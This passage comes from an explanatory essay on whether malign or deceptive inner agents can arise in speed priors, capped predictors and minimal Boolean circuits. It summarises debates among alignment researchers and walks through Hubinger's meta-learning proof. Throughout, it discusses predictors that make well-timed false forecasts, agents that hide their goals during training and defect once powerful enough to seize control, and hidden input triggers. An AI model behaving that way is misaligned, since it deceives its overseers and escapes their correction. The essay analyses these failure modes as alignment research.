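to that loss, where $D_n$ grows no faster than log *n*. For a deterministic sequence, the number of errors is at most logarithmic in *n*. The corresponding bound for Solomonoff's method is a fixed total, whereas this one keeps growing, though slowly. If the invented direct predictor prints the data exactly, the bound allows about 1.4 million errors over the period in the example. Agents who need a single false forecast at the right moment can easily stay within it.

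Schmidhuber's prior has the same logarithmic guarantee for deterministic sequences that a program can compute in polynomial time. How well it predicts random processes is still an open question. Reproducing a random bit takes about one bit of program, and the prior counts program length twice, so the proof that works for $S_{Kt}$ gives only a trivial bound.

Both priors are computable, unlike Solomonoff's, but slow to compute. The paper gives methods that approximate Schmidhuber's prior in time exponential in the length of the string and $S_{Kt}$ in doubly exponential time. It also proves that no polynomial-time method can approximate either prior closely for every string. If one could, then a sequence whose next symbol is always the one to which the predictor assigns the lower probability would also be computable in polynomial time. The predictor would be wrong about every symbol in that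 sequence, which contradicts the loss bounds, since they guarantee few errors on any sequence computable in polynomial time.

*A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) restricts the speed prior to programs of a fixed length, which avoids the computation needed to run every program for every length of time.

### Predicting under a hard cap

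A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* proposed a computable, capped version of Solomonoff's method. It gives equal weight to all bit strings of length *N* and runs each as a program for at most *T* steps. Shorter programs still get more weight because they can be padded to length *N* in more ways. In total, the method loses at most *K* bits of accuracy relative to any predictor that fits within the limits, where *K* is that predictor's complexity. The commenter saw no reason to expect such a method to misbehave.

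Another commenter replied that the cap usually excludes our own universe from the hypotheses, because physics takes too much computation to simulate. The proposer answered that most of science is finding approximations that take less computation. The commenter objected that scientists judge a theory by its own complexity and do not count the approximations they use to work out its consequences. Under a cap they would have to count them, because a program must either contain its approximations or derive them within *T* steps.

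The cap therefore removes the intended program along with the simulated worlds. The critic suggested that the best remaining program might be an efficient learning procedure with its own prior and possibly its own goals. The proposer thought that a general learner running a particular predictor would almost never be the shortest way to write that predictor. The critic replied that many learners could be shorter than a description of a moderately complex world. The critic's suggestion does not depend on a simulated universe, but neither side offered a proof.

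They also disagreed about the error bound. The critic pointed out that inner agents could still choose when to make their few deliberate errors, and offered perhaps $400 for a post explaining why such bounds would exclude these agents from the prior. The proposer acknowledged that the bound assumes programs can only print predictions. A program on real hardware might interfere with the machine.

Filan and colleagues describe an older method, which Vovk introduced in 1989. The user fixes in advance how much program text the method may read and how long it may run, both as functions of the length of the data. Vovk proved that with a logarithmic limit on text and a polynomial limit on time, a polynomial-time predictor can handle every process within the limits. It may fail on processes just outside them. $S_{Kt}$ doesn't require the user to choose limits, but it takes far more computation.

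### Who pays for malign intent

Xu replied to the objection that malign predictors must be longer by arguing that the agents form their plans while the program runs. Malign intent then adds to the program's running time instead of its length, and the universal prior does not penalize running time.

Under a tight cap, the program has no time to simulate agents evolving from a few simple rules. If it is to contain agents, its text must describe them more or less fully formed, along with any aims they cannot work out quickly. Suppose that adding a harmful goal to the million-bit direct predictor takes 50 bits. The altered program then starts with about a quadrillionth of the original's weight and, like *Switch* against *Ones*, cannot catch up while the two make the same predictions. This restores the objection that malign programs are more complex.

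A limit on running time also gives less protection if a malign program can quickly work out what to aim for. Suppose the best predictor within the limit already contains a general reasoner, which needs some objective. Other goals may take no more bits to write than "predict well". A reasoner with almost any lasting goal might quickly conclude that it should predict well until an important decision arrives. The malign program would then be no longer than one that aims only to predict well, and would need extra running time only to deliberate. It is a guess that good predictors under realistic limits would contain such a reasoner.

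The penalty for deliberation depends on the type of limit. If deliberation doubles the running time of the direct predictor from $10^{15}$ to $2 \times 10^{15}$ steps, a logarithmic penalty adds one bit. A linear penalty of one bit per trillion steps adds 1,000 bits, which reduces the program's weight to almost nothing. A cap adds no penalty if the total running time stays below it and excludes the program otherwise. A cap is therefore very effective against worlds in which life has to evolve, but it doesn't penalize scheming by a program with time to spare. Ranking circuits by their number of gates is closer to a linear penalty, because every gate adds to the total.

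A limit on running time also restricts how much the agents can learn about the user. Xu suggests choosing the universal machine based on precise historical data, so that agents would have to simulate history in detail to find out which version of the prior to target. He notes that some worlds might have the resources to do this. Under a tight limit, the agents' research must fit within the program's allowed running time, which makes such worlds much rarer.

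### Agents who cannot compute the prior they target

In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, nostalgebraist argues that limits on computation undermine the argument even when it is applied to the universal prior. The agents live inside computable programs, so they cannot compute the universal prior or simulate anyone who uses it. Anyone they find by searching through computable worlds must be using something else, presumably a computable approximation. The agents' actions affect the universal prior but may not affect the approximation. The agents also need to know which effects they would prefer.

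Simulating the users also creates a delay. A procedure that resembles the universal prior runs many programs, and the agents' own program should be among them. To watch a user, the agents must simulate the user's world, including the user's procedure, which runs a copy of the agents' world. The copy runs more slowly because the agents must also simulate irrelevant galaxies and all the other programs. Suppose that each tick of the copy takes them a million ticks. If the procedure reads their world's output at tick $10^{30}$, they will not see this happen in the copy until tick $10^{36}$ of their own world, when it is too late to change what was read.

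nostalgebraist acknowledges that the agents might infer the future without simulating it. Guessing where the user will read their output may be easy, since a channel used once will probably be used again. Working out what to send is harder, because it requires predictions about the user's world over an extremely long period.

The other part of nostalgebraist's objection is that any procedure people would actually use must limit running time, because nobody can wait forever for an answer. A sensible designer would also favor the faster programs among those that finish, so that a search that has to stop early misses the slow ones. The agents' program is slow because it simulates a whole world. He concludes that such agents can influence the universal prior but cannot understand it well enough to benefit. He thinks they can understand something like a speed prior, but their program is too slow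 to influence it.

The table of penalties shows that this conclusion holds only if the limit on running time is strong. Under a cap or a linear penalty, a world that runs for $10^{120}$ steps has essentially no influence. Under a logarithmic penalty, it loses only a few hundred bits, so it may keep most of its influence if the competing programs are much longer. Another commenter made a similar point about approximations that run every program up to some length for a limited time. Programs with agents in them would contribute exactly zero to such an approximation with any computing power we could have, but they would be included in a universe with vastly more.

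nostalgebraist also makes a more general claim. It is hard to see how one item in a search could understand the whole search well enough to steer it. If it could, there would be little need for the other items. The argument therefore needs a gap between the computing power required to run a predictor and the power required to manipulate it.

A commenter replied that such gaps are common. If a government consults ten experts, one of them can guess which signals the government will use to decide whom to trust, and can exploit those signals without building a copy of the government. Someone else objected that the other nine experts can do the same. The first commenter answered that the best player will win, and that people can play such a game well even though they have to think about one another. He also conceded that a malign program must use a more efficient algorithm than the procedure that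 selects it. If the procedure made the best use of its computing power, no inner agent could outpredict the alternatives. He doubted that the procedures people actually build are that efficient.

In her review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Kosoy imagines an AI that estimates statistically which simple universes produce civilizations and what those civilizations tend to want, without running any of the universes in detail. A limit on running time that excludes programs containing whole worlds would still allow this kind of reasoning. She therefore expects the attack to apply to speed priors as well, provided that the AI favors simple explanations, treats its own observations as the thing to be explained and can reason well enough to make these estimates. Her argument is informal, and she considers it dangerous to rely on an AI being too weak to reason this way.

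### Does the approximation matter?

The commenter who gave the example of the experts also defended using an idealized theory. They argued that we can assume the agents approximate the universal prior well, even if we don't know how they do it, and correct for the most important differences later. If all practical predictors turned out to favor fast computations, theorists could redo the analysis.

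nostalgebraist answered with a comparison from applied mathematics. Physicists often study a simple system with a small added effect, whose size they call ε. Usually a tiny ε changes the behavior only slightly. In a singular perturbation problem, however, any ε above zero changes it qualitatively. Air has very little viscosity, but setting it to zero removes the thin layer of slowed air next to an aircraft wing, and that layer affects the forces on the whole wing.

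He suspects that the malign prior argument is singular in this sense. If the agents could compute the universal prior exactly, the prior inside their world would be the same as the prior outside, and a single loop of self-reference would have to be consistent. With an approximation, the inner prior contains different agents, who use a coarser approximation, which contains agents who use an even coarser one, and so on. Each level affects the one above, so we need to know whether the series converges, and to what, a question that doesn't arise in the exact version. We also have no reason to suppose that the error can be made very small, because no single program can approximate the universal prior arbitrarily well.

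The other commenter agreed that this was the crux and that the argument fails if the problem is singular, but he thought the problem probably was not singular. He gave the example of chess programs, which have to model an opponent who is modeling them. Some do well even if they treat moves far enough ahead as random. He also mentioned reflective oracles, theoretical devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. These oracles avoid contradictions by giving random answers where necessary.

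A third participant doubted that agents could send messages through such an oracle. If they try to do the opposite of what it predicts, the only consistent answer is a coin toss. If they try to do whatever it predicts, many answers are consistent, and the theory does not determine which one the oracle gives. Another participant replied that even a partly determined answer can carry information. If there are $2^{100}$ possible actions and only two are consistent, the oracle has narrowed the choice by 99 bits. Both wanted a formal model but neither had one, so the claim that agents can manipulate the universal prior through approximations remains unproved.

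Another suggestion was that some universes with short descriptions might let their inhabitants consult the universal prior directly. The inhabitants would then not need to approximate it, but such universes would have to permit computations that no ordinary program can perform.

### Approximations may never agree

A separate mathematical result is that computable approximations to Solomonoff's method need not converge with one another. This makes it harder to carry conclusions from the universal prior over to anything computable. One standard objection to the method is that it depends on the choice of universal machine, and the usual reply is that versions based on different machines almost surely converge as data accumulate. Another is that nobody can compute it, and the usual reply is that people can use approximations. These replies conflict because the convergence in the first need not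 hold for the approximations in the second.

The reason is a theorem that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. Any computable method that assigns proper probabilities to sequences must give zero probability to some computable sequence. As in the proof about speed priors, this sequence always continues with the symbol to which the method assigns the lower probability. That probability is never above one half, so the probability of the whole sequence shrinks to zero. Solomonoff's prior can give every computable sequence some weight only because it is uncomputable.

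Two approximations can each give positive probability to a sequence that the other rules out, and the convergence theorem then no longer applies. Nielsen and Stewart proved in 2018 that in such cases at least one of the approximations must give some probability to the two moving towards complete disagreement as they receive more of the same data. Requiring all acceptable approximations to rule out the same sequences would restore convergence, but would mean excluding some computable patterns in advance.

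Even approximating a single version is difficult. Estimates of *M*(*x*) never get worse as more programs run, but a forecast is the ratio of two such estimates, so extra computation can temporarily make the forecast worse.

Given these results, the agents would have to guess which approximation is being used as well as which machine, and the differences between approximations may never disappear. The results don't show whether any given approximation is malign, and neither would a proof that the universal prior is malign.

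## Whether the smallest circuit for a task can be deceptive

Counting gates is a strict way to limit computation. In *Open question*, Christiano asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem could be an inner agent. His example was the smallest circuit that predicts his behavior to some level of accuracy. He suspected that it could not, and that inner agents are not a problem when selecting only for computational efficiency. He gave intuitions for this conjecture but no proof.

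Ranking circuits by size removes most of the mechanism that the malign prior argument relies on. Christiano remarked in a later discussion that a model under this kind of penalty might as well build in everything that doesn't depend on the input. A simulated world that evolves for $10^{120}$ steps before it receives any data goes through the same history every time. The smallest circuit would skip that history and store, at most, the parts of the final state that affect its answers, though those parts might include an agent.

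Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, an early reference page on inner agents, lists conditions that would make a search safe. One is that the candidates are too limited to contain an agent, which, according to the page, is probably true of three-layer feedforward networks with fewer than a trillion neurons. Circuits in general don't meet this condition, since a large enough circuit can do whatever a time-limited program can. So if the smallest circuit for a task is safe, it must be because it is the smallest.

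### What it means to solve a problem

A definition from the discussion under Christiano's post makes the question more precise. Take a probability distribution *D* over inputs of *n* bits, and a scoring function *R* that gives each pair of input and output a number between −1 and 1. A circuit *C* solves the problem if its average score is at least zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[R(x, C(x))] \ge 0$$

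The minimal circuit is the passing circuit with the fewest gates. It can fail on some inputs as long as its average score is high enough, and it can do anything on inputs that *D* never produces. If *R* gives good scores to catastrophic outputs, the minimal circuit may produce them. The discussion acknowledged that the assumption about *R* and *D* needed to rule this out is very hard to state.

### The pruning argument

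Christiano's main intuition is that an agent with ulterior motives wastes gates. Written out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Suppose the smallest circuit for a task contains an agent that predicts well only because this serves some other aim.
2. The circuit then uses some gates to make the prediction and others to work out whether it should predict well.
3. On every input that affects the score, it concludes that it should.
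4. Delete the gates that reach this conclusion and put a constant "yes" in their place.
5. The new circuit gives the same outputs on those inputs with fewer gates, so the original was not the smallest.

The new circuit also cannot decide to stop predicting well. The gate counts below are made-up figures for a circuit that outputs a 20-bit forecast.

| Part of the circuit | With the agent | After pruning |
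|---|---|---|
| Making the honest forecast | 900,000 | 900,000 |
| Working out whether honesty serves the agent's aim | 80,000 | 0 |
| Preparing a harmful forecast | 20,000 | 0 |
| Choosing which forecast to output | 61 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000,061 | 900,000 |

The argument also applies to some harmful behavior that involves no reasoning. A circuit that changed its answers whenever its input contained a particular 30-bit trigger, much as *Switch* changes its rule after a thousand places, would need a few dozen gates to detect the trigger. If the trigger never occurs under *D*, those gates can also be removed.

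Any possible reduction in size disqualifies a circuit when only the smallest one counts. Speed priors penalize small inefficiencies much less. If each gate in the table took one step of running time, a logarithmic penalty would favor the pruned version by only 0.15 bits, or about 11 per cent more weight. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, tried a similar argument on the speed prior in *Exorcizing the Speed Prior?* (2018). He called his argument "very fake" and thought the speed prior was harder to defend than minimal circuits.

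Christiano's other intuition is that an agent that solves the problem must do the work somewhere, so it already contains a circuit for that work. Searching for the smallest circuit covers every possible way to extract it. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had explored a related idea in *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* (2017). She imagined an agent that wants to send a rocket to Neptune and can either think about rockets or simulate an alien civilization and ask it for a design. The aliens might supply a working rocket that also carries robots programmed to serve them. Taylor found it strange that thinking about aliens who think about rockets could work better than thinking about rockets.

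In her formal version, a design succeeds if its hash starts with 100 zeros. A hash function scrambles its input unpredictably, so finding such a design by trial and error would take around $2^{100}$ attempts. The aliens know two designs that pass, one treacherous and one safe, and they send the treacherous one. The agent can check that it passes but cannot find an alternative. If the agent knew everything the aliens know, it would ignore them and choose the safe design.

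A minimal circuit would not need the aliens, because it could store a successful design however hard that design was to find. But removing them could still leave the treacherous design, which takes no more gates to store than the safe one and scores just as well if the score depends only on whether the rocket arrives. A commenter on Christiano's post raised a similar problem about finding the shortest route through a set of cities. When several routes are equally short, a program that tries them in turn reports whichever it tried first, so the search order could favor someone's preferred route without lowering the score.

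Taylor moved towards the opposite view twelve days later, in *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti-daemon immune system* (2017). She pictured an efficient agent as a hierarchy that hands subgoals to subagents, which hand smaller subgoals to their own subagents. A goal can become corrupted at each handover, so she expected efficient agents to contain hostile subagents and to spend resources on controlling them. Extra security at every level could require many more resources. If each of ten levels multiplied the resources needed by 1.1, the total would be about 2.6 times as high.

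If Taylor is right, the smallest circuit for some tasks might contain both the subagents and the controls on them. This requires delegation to need a smaller circuit than every method that avoids agents, which she did not show. A commenter replied that many powerful optimizing systems don't seem to work this way, and that the brain's visual system, for example, never seems to attempt a takeover.

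### Why this is not a proof

The conjecture has no exact statement, because inner agents have no precise definition. Christiano expected to develop better concepts by working on the problem, rather than to find a clean definition first and then prove that minimal circuits contain no such agent. He also expected to have to assume that the task is "generic", to exclude tasks that already contain goal-directed reasoning.

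Without such an assumption the conjecture is false. One commenter described the task of taking a Turing machine, written as a string of $10^{100}$ bits, and outputting its first $10^{100}$ states. The smallest circuit for this task simulates a human mind whenever its input describes a machine that does. To exclude this example, we would have to say when a task has an agent in it, which is about as hard as defining an inner agent.

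The pruning argument also depends on the circuit having separate parts for predicting and for deciding whether to predict. A circuit that forecasts human behavior may need to work out how people will pursue their goals, and it could use the same gates to pursue a goal of its own. If 79,000 of the 80,000 planning gates in the example also contributed to the forecast, pruning could remove at most 1,000 of them. In other circuits, every gate might contribute to the forecast, and fixing the decision at "yes" might then take additional gates to separate it from the rest of the computation.

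Cryptographic obfuscation is an extreme form of entanglement. It turns a circuit into a larger one that behaves identically but is practically impossible to understand. Christiano noted that if someone obfuscates a circuit containing an agent, no efficient procedure can shrink the result to a smaller circuit that still solves the problem. This rules out the most natural kind of proof, which would give an efficient procedure for shrinking any circuit that contains an agent.

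A commenter objected that the proof doesn't have to give a method for constructing the smaller circuit, only to show that one exists. Another asked whether every obfuscated circuit has a plain version that is at least as small. Christiano agreed, since obfuscation starts with a plain circuit and makes it bigger, and said this was why he believed the conjecture. Obfuscated circuits are therefore not counterexamples, but they show how thoroughly a circuit's parts can be mixed together. A proof would have to cover all such mixtures, including those that weren't produced by obfuscating a simpler circuit.

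Even a proof that the smallest circuit is safe would not help anyone find it. There are more than $10^{3,000}$ ways to wire 1,000 gates to 100 inputs, so checking them all is impossible in practice. A developer whose circuit contained a hidden agent might know that a smaller circuit existed but have no way to find it.

### Upstream and downstream agents

Natural selection is the usual example of a search that produced inner agents. LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* explains that it selected for reproductive fitness and produced humans, whose goals no longer reliably match fitness. In a comment on Christiano's post, Wei Dai pointed out that this mismatch came from too little computation, whereas Christiano had attributed the universal prior's problem to too much. Humans could not have worked out from first principles how to maximize their fitness, so evolution gave them goals that promoted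 it in their ancestral environment, such as eating tasty food and making friends. Dai asked whether the smallest circuit for the same task would also have such goals built in and keep pursuing them after conditions changed.

Suppose it takes 500,000 gates to reason from "leave many descendants" to "eat this fruit", while an appetite for sweet things takes 2,000. If both do equally well during selection, the smallest circuit has the appetite. In a world full of cheap sugar, the appetite becomes harmful. Pruning would not have removed the appetite, because the circuit contains no reasoning about whether to pursue fitness that could be cut.

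Christiano accepted the point and distinguished two kinds of agent. Let *X* be whatever the search selects for. An upstream agent directly pursues something that leads to *X* in training, as appetite led to fitness. A downstream agent pursues something that *X* leads to. For example, it might want to survive and predict well because it realizes that only good predictors survive. The pruning argument depends on removing this extra reasoning, so Christiano concluded that the argument plausibly applies only to downstream agents, which are deceptive in the stricter sense. An upstream agent has no need to hide anything, but its behavior may become harmful in new conditions, which makes it deceptive in the looser sense.

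He had always thought upstream agents were much more likely than downstream ones but much easier to handle, because developers can test them in a wide range of situations and see where their goals differ from the developers' own. A downstream agent would look for the first opportunity to defect unnoticed. That opportunity might come only once the agent is powerful enough to seize control, which is very hard to test for. Dai was less confident about testing, since developers might not know what to do after a failed test and less careful competitors could overtake them.

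Christiano was unsure whether upstream and downstream agents can be cleanly separated. He said people usually describe inner agents as starting upstream and becoming downstream as they improve. A commenter sketched how this might happen. An agent with some other goal does well at *X*, notices that training selects for *X*, and infers that the training process will discard it if its real goal becomes apparent. It then pursues *X* deliberately until training ends. In a minimal circuit, this change would require gates for reasoning about the training process. If the agent's original drives already earned a passing score, those gates would be unnecessary, and the pruning argument would apply to them. The argument would be much weaker if the task already required the circuit to reason about people and institutions.

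The commenter Eli applied the pruning argument to humans and found little to cut. Humans pursue their own goals and promote fitness as a side effect, rather than having one part that promotes fitness and another that waits for a chance to betray evolution. Eli had no strong intuition about whether a similar brain that aimed directly at spreading its genes would be smaller, because goals account for almost none of a brain's size. A better design might be much smaller and still have the wrong goals. Eli also saw no good reason why pursuing fitness indirectly should work better than pursuing it directly, and attributed the indirect approach in humans to evolution's limited ability to search. Dai's comment suggests that a built-in drive could work better because it avoids the computation needed to work out what fitness requires.

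Another commenter worried about agents that do just well enough to survive selection. If no circuit without an agent can exceed 97 per cent accuracy, an agent capable of 99 per cent could deliver 98 and use the remaining 1 per cent of inputs for its own purposes. Someone replied that a downstream agent would do better to deliver the full 99 until it had a real opportunity. The example's premise also conflicts with Christiano's intuition that the useful part of any agent's work can be done without the agent. If that is right, a smaller circuit could match the agent's accuracy, so the smallest circuit would not contain the agent.

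### Counterexamples from the comments

One proposed counterexample is a circuit that predicts what Paul would say about a question after *n* steps of thought, for any *n* up to *k*. An obvious design simulates *k* steps in a chain and uses a selector to output the answer after step *n*. If *k* is 10, each step takes 100,000 gates, and the selector takes about 400, this circuit has about 1,000,400 gates. A circuit without the selector, which always outputs the answer after the tenth step, has 1,000,000. The smaller circuit still answers every training question correctly if the simulated Paul resolves never to change his answer after the first step on any question that might occur in training. On questions he recognizes as coming from outside training, he can use the additional steps to plot against the user.

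Someone pointed out in a reply that this circuit is not the smallest either. If Paul never changes his answer during training, a circuit with a single step does just as well and needs only 100,000 gates.

Changing the training questions can repair the counterexample. Suppose easy questions always come with *n* = 1 and hard ones with *n* = 10. The hard questions need all ten steps, so a single step no longer passes. The full chain without a selector does pass, provided Paul leaves his easy answers alone. If the user later asks an easy question that Paul recognizes as new, the circuit gives him nine more steps than it should. This version is also inconclusive, because a smaller circuit might leave out Paul's ability to recognize new questions. The commenter who proposed the example expected that ability to be difficult to remove if Paul were a neural network because of entanglement, since the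 parts that recognize new questions would also affect his ordinary answers.

Another commenter imagined training a circuit to predict an opponent's moves in a series of games. The opponent knows the later games will be different, so during training it imitates a player whose strategy invites a response that is easy to beat. The commenter argued that the smallest accurate circuit would contain the imitated player, and that someone using the circuit would win in training and lose afterwards.

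This example shows that a minimal circuit can fail badly when an adversary controls its training data, but the deception comes entirely from the adversary. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock in every training game, so the circuit learns to predict rock and the user learns to play paper. When the stakes rise, the opponent switches to scissors. A circuit that always predicts rock needs no gates, since its output is constant, and it contains no agent. A huge lookup table trained on the same games would make the same mistake.

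Another counterexample concerns a possible definition, under which a circuit contains an inner agent if it shows more optimization than its task requires. Suppose the task is to predict a powerful agent whose actions are replaced by random ones 5 per cent of the time. The smallest circuit that predicts well won't have gates for memorizing the random actions. It will always output the action the agent intended, so someone who followed its outputs would pursue the agent's goals more effectively than the agent does.

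One participant objected that this makes the predictions easy to tell apart from the agent's real behavior, because they serve the agent's goals too well. Christiano answered that the task could be to guess the next action with high enough probability, which doesn't require the circuit to reproduce the agent's errors. With that task, the example is a counterexample to the proposed definition, but it doesn't show that a minimal circuit would develop goals of its own, because the circuit has only copied the agent's goals.

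Christiano later asked whether the search for minimal circuits can itself produce deception or plays no part in it. In these examples, the hostile or goal-directed behavior always comes from whatever the circuit is predicting. The search makes some difference in two of them. In one it removes the noise from the agent's actions, and in the other it removes the selector that would have stopped Paul in time. It contributes nothing to the opponent's trick. None of the examples shows an agent emerging in a task that didn't already involve one. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019) argues that this could happen if the smallest circuit does its own learning, and Christiano later found the argument reasonably convincing.

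### Size and simplicity together

Christiano did not think his question mattered much in itself, because he believed almost all realistic learning procedures are strongly biased toward simplicity. He thought it was worth studying because people have unusually strong intuitions about it and because it resembles more important problems.

A preference for short descriptions can reverse the effect of pruning. Removing an agent's reasoning reduces the number of gates, but the circuit may then have to store many conclusions that the agent would have worked out itself. Suppose a general reasoner with a single goal takes 5,000 bits to describe and uses 500,000 gates, while a collection of built-in habits that performs equally well takes 40,000 bits and 20,000 gates. Minimizing gates alone would select the habits, minimizing description length alone would select the reasoner, and a learning procedure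 that penalizes both gates and description length could select either one. So a proof that the smallest circuit contains no inner agents would not cover a procedure that also prefers short descriptions.

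## Learning inside the smallest circuit

The pruning argument works by deleting gates that an honest circuit would not need. In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, Hubinger describes a circuit that may have no such gates. The circuit has no aims of its own, but each time an input arrives, it uses a learning procedure to build a policy, meaning a rule for choosing outputs, and then runs that policy. One of these policies could be deceptive.

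Suppose each input contains twenty labeled pictures and one unlabeled picture, and the circuit has to label the last one. The labeling rule changes between inputs, so labels might depend on the animal in the picture for one input and the background color for another. The same picture can therefore need different labels on different inputs, and the circuit has to work out the rule from the examples. People handle such problems by training a model on the examples and running it on the new picture. Hubinger finds it plausible that the smallest circuit does the same. Researchers call this meta-learning because a selection process picks a procedure that itself learns.

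### Why pruning misses a learned policy

A circuit's gates are fixed, so a policy it learns exists only as a pattern of signals on its wires. A crude learner might test 49 candidate policies on the twenty examples and keep the best. Running a candidate on one picture takes 10,000 gates, so testing them all takes 9.8 million. Another 10,000 gates run the winner on the new picture, and 190,000 propose and compare candidates, which brings the total to 10 million.

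Suppose the winning policy spends 3,000 of its 10,000 operations checking for a chance to do harm. A policy without the check would need fewer operations, but the circuit would still have 10 million gates, because the part that runs policies must be able to run any candidate. Minimizing the gate count therefore doesn't favor the harmless version.

The circuit could search more thoroughly for policies that need little computation, but without loops it needs separate gates for every candidate it tests. Testing a million candidates would take 200 billion gates. The smallest circuit will use the learning procedure that reaches a passing score with the fewest gates, even if the policies it finds use more computation than necessary. Hubinger's central observation is that the fastest way to search for a policy does not find the policy that runs fastest.

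He also gives a reason to expect harmful policies. If real-world data mostly follow simple patterns, a fast learner must favor simple policies to some extent. He thinks the simplest policy for a complex task is likely to be an optimizer with a simple goal, and most simple goals are not the intended one. Learning inside the circuit would then bring back the preference for short descriptions that gate counting had removed from the selection of the circuit itself.

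The version of the argument that applies here is much weaker than the one for the universal prior. The learned policy must run on the gates the circuit provides, so it cannot simulate a world in which agents evolve. It is like a program under a hard cap on running time, which can scheme without penalty if it has time to spare. To scheme deliberately, it would also need enough gates to model its own training, and the smallest circuit has only the gates its tasks require. A policy that is deceptive only in the looser sense does not need such a model.

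### The proof

Hubinger describes each task as a Markov decision process, a standard model of a problem in which someone acts step by step. A task $T$ consists of

- a set of states $X_T$ and a set of actions $A_T$
- the probability $p_T(x)$ of starting in state *x*
- the probability $P_T(x' \mid x,a)$ that action *a* in state *x* leads to state *x′*
- the reward $r_T(x,a)$ for taking action *a* in state *x*.

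In the picture example, each labeling rule is one task. The state contains the twenty examples and the new picture, the action is a label, and the reward is 1 for the right label and 0 otherwise.

A policy π chooses an action in every state. $V_T(\pi \mid x)$ is its expected total reward when it starts in state *x*, and $V_T(\pi)$ is the average of that value over the starting states. $C(\pi,x)$ means that π behaves deceptively in state *x*. A policy counts as deceptive if $C(\pi,x)$ holds for at least one state *x*.

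Take a finite set of tasks 𝒯 and a pass mark *B*. Let $\pi_{\text{learn}}$ be the smallest circuit whose average score over the set reaches the pass mark:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{T\in\mathcal{T}} V_T(\pi_{\text{learn}}) \ge B$$

Hubinger assumes that this circuit learns a policy and runs it, and that the set of tasks includes one, $T_{\text{bad}}$, on which the learned policy is deceptive. He then combines all the tasks into a single task $T^*$.

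1. The states of $T^*$ are the disjoint union of the states of all the tasks, $X^* = \bigsqcup_T X_T$. This means that every state carries the name of the task it came from.
2. In a state from task *T*, the available actions are those of *T*.
3. The starting probabilities are $p^*(x) = p_T(x)/|\mathcal{T}|$.
4. Transitions within a task stay as they were, and the probability of moving from one task to another is zero.
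5. The rewards stay the same.
6. The pass mark stays the same, $B^* = B$.

Doing $T^*$ amounts to drawing one of the old tasks at random and doing it to the end. The expected score on $T^*$ is therefore

$$V_{T^*}(\pi) = \sum_{T\in\mathcal{T}}\;\sum_{x\in X_T}\frac{p_T(x)}{|\mathcal{T}|}\,V_T(\pi \mid x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{T\in\mathcal{T}} V_T(\pi)$$

which is exactly the average that defined $\pi_{\text{learn}}$. With two tasks and scores of 0.95 and 0.87, for example, both sides equal 0.91. The same circuits pass in both cases, so the smallest of them is also the same. The states of $T_{\text{bad}}$ are among the states of $T^*$, and $\pi_{\text{learn}}$ behaves deceptively in one of them. The smallest circuit for the single task $T^*$ is therefore deceptive.

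The algebra is sound under two conditions. First, the circuit must be able to read the task's name in the original set as well as in $T^*$, or merging the tasks would give it new information. Second, $T_{\text{bad}}$ must already be in the set when we look for the smallest circuit. Hubinger's informal version starts with tasks for which learning is the best method, then adds one on which learning goes wrong. Adding that task could change which circuit is smallest, so the assumption that learning is the best method has to hold for the enlarged set.

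The circuit can also behave terribly on $T_{\text{bad}}$ and still pass, because only its average score has to be high. With 2,000 tasks scored between 0 and 1, scoring 0 instead of 1 on one task lowers the average by only 0.0005.

A commenter noticed that the proof never uses the meaning of *C*. We could replace "behaves deceptively" with "outputs a prime number", and every line would still hold. The proof doesn't use the assumption about learning either. It requires only a set of tasks whose smallest circuit has the property on at least one task. The converse is trivial because a single task is also a set with one member. So the proof shows that two open problems are equivalent: whether a smallest circuit for a set of tasks can be deceptive, and whether a smallest circuit for one task can.

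Hubinger agreed that the result could be much more general, but said that the account of inner learning is meant to make the premises believable. He would be a lot less confident of the premises in other settings.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| For some natural set of tasks, the smallest circuit learns a policy and runs it | Assumed, by analogy with how people solve such tasks |
| On a task in that set, the learned policy is deceptive | Assumed, from the argument about simple policies |
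| The set and the combined task have the same smallest circuit | Proved |
| The smallest circuit for the combined task is deceptive | Follows if the assumptions hold |
| The combined task is natural | Argued, since varied environments may require learning anyway |

### When learning takes fewer gates than storing answers

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted that the smallest circuit would learn. People use machine learning to recognize images because they cannot write a program that does it directly, but such a program would be faster if they could find it. Christiano was optimistic because he expected minimizing computation to remove anything superfluous. Shah thought that, by the same reasoning, it would remove an inner search and leave only the result. If there were several possible tasks, a chain of "if" statements could identify the task and run the best policy for it.

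Hubinger accepts that the smallest circuit for a few tasks probably looks like a lookup table. But a table grows with every task, whereas a learner can handle new tasks with the same gates. If storing a policy takes 10,000 gates per task and a learner that handles all the tasks takes 10 million, the table is smaller for fewer than 1,000 tasks and larger for more than 1,000. This threshold depends on the pass mark. If the pass mark is 90 per cent and each stored policy is perfect, the table can leave out a tenth of the tasks, which raises the threshold to about 1,111.

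Shah did not expect the smallest circuit to be a plain table either. He thought of the table mainly as an aid to intuition and expected the smallest circuit to combine very good heuristics that solve the tasks directly. The figures below, also invented, add a design with 2 million gates of shared heuristics and 1,000 more gates for each task.

| Number of tasks | Stored policies | Shared heuristics | Learner |
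|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 million | 2.1 million | 10 million |
| 1,000 | 10 million | 3 million | 10 million |
| 5,000 | 50 million | 7 million | 10 million |
| 20,000 | 200 million | 22 million | 10 million |

Shared heuristics move the crossing from 1,000 tasks to 8,000. As long as each new task takes extra gates, a learner of fixed size will eventually be the smaller circuit. If the heuristics cover new tasks with no extra gates, it may never be. Hubinger's example was finding the lowest point of an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function. He would be surprised if anything beat a method like gradient descent on the infinite set of such functions, and he thought it would be hard to beat even on a large finite set. Shah replied that learning is what you do when you don't know enough about a problem to write down good heuristics at once. Neither proved anything about the sizes of actual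 circuits.

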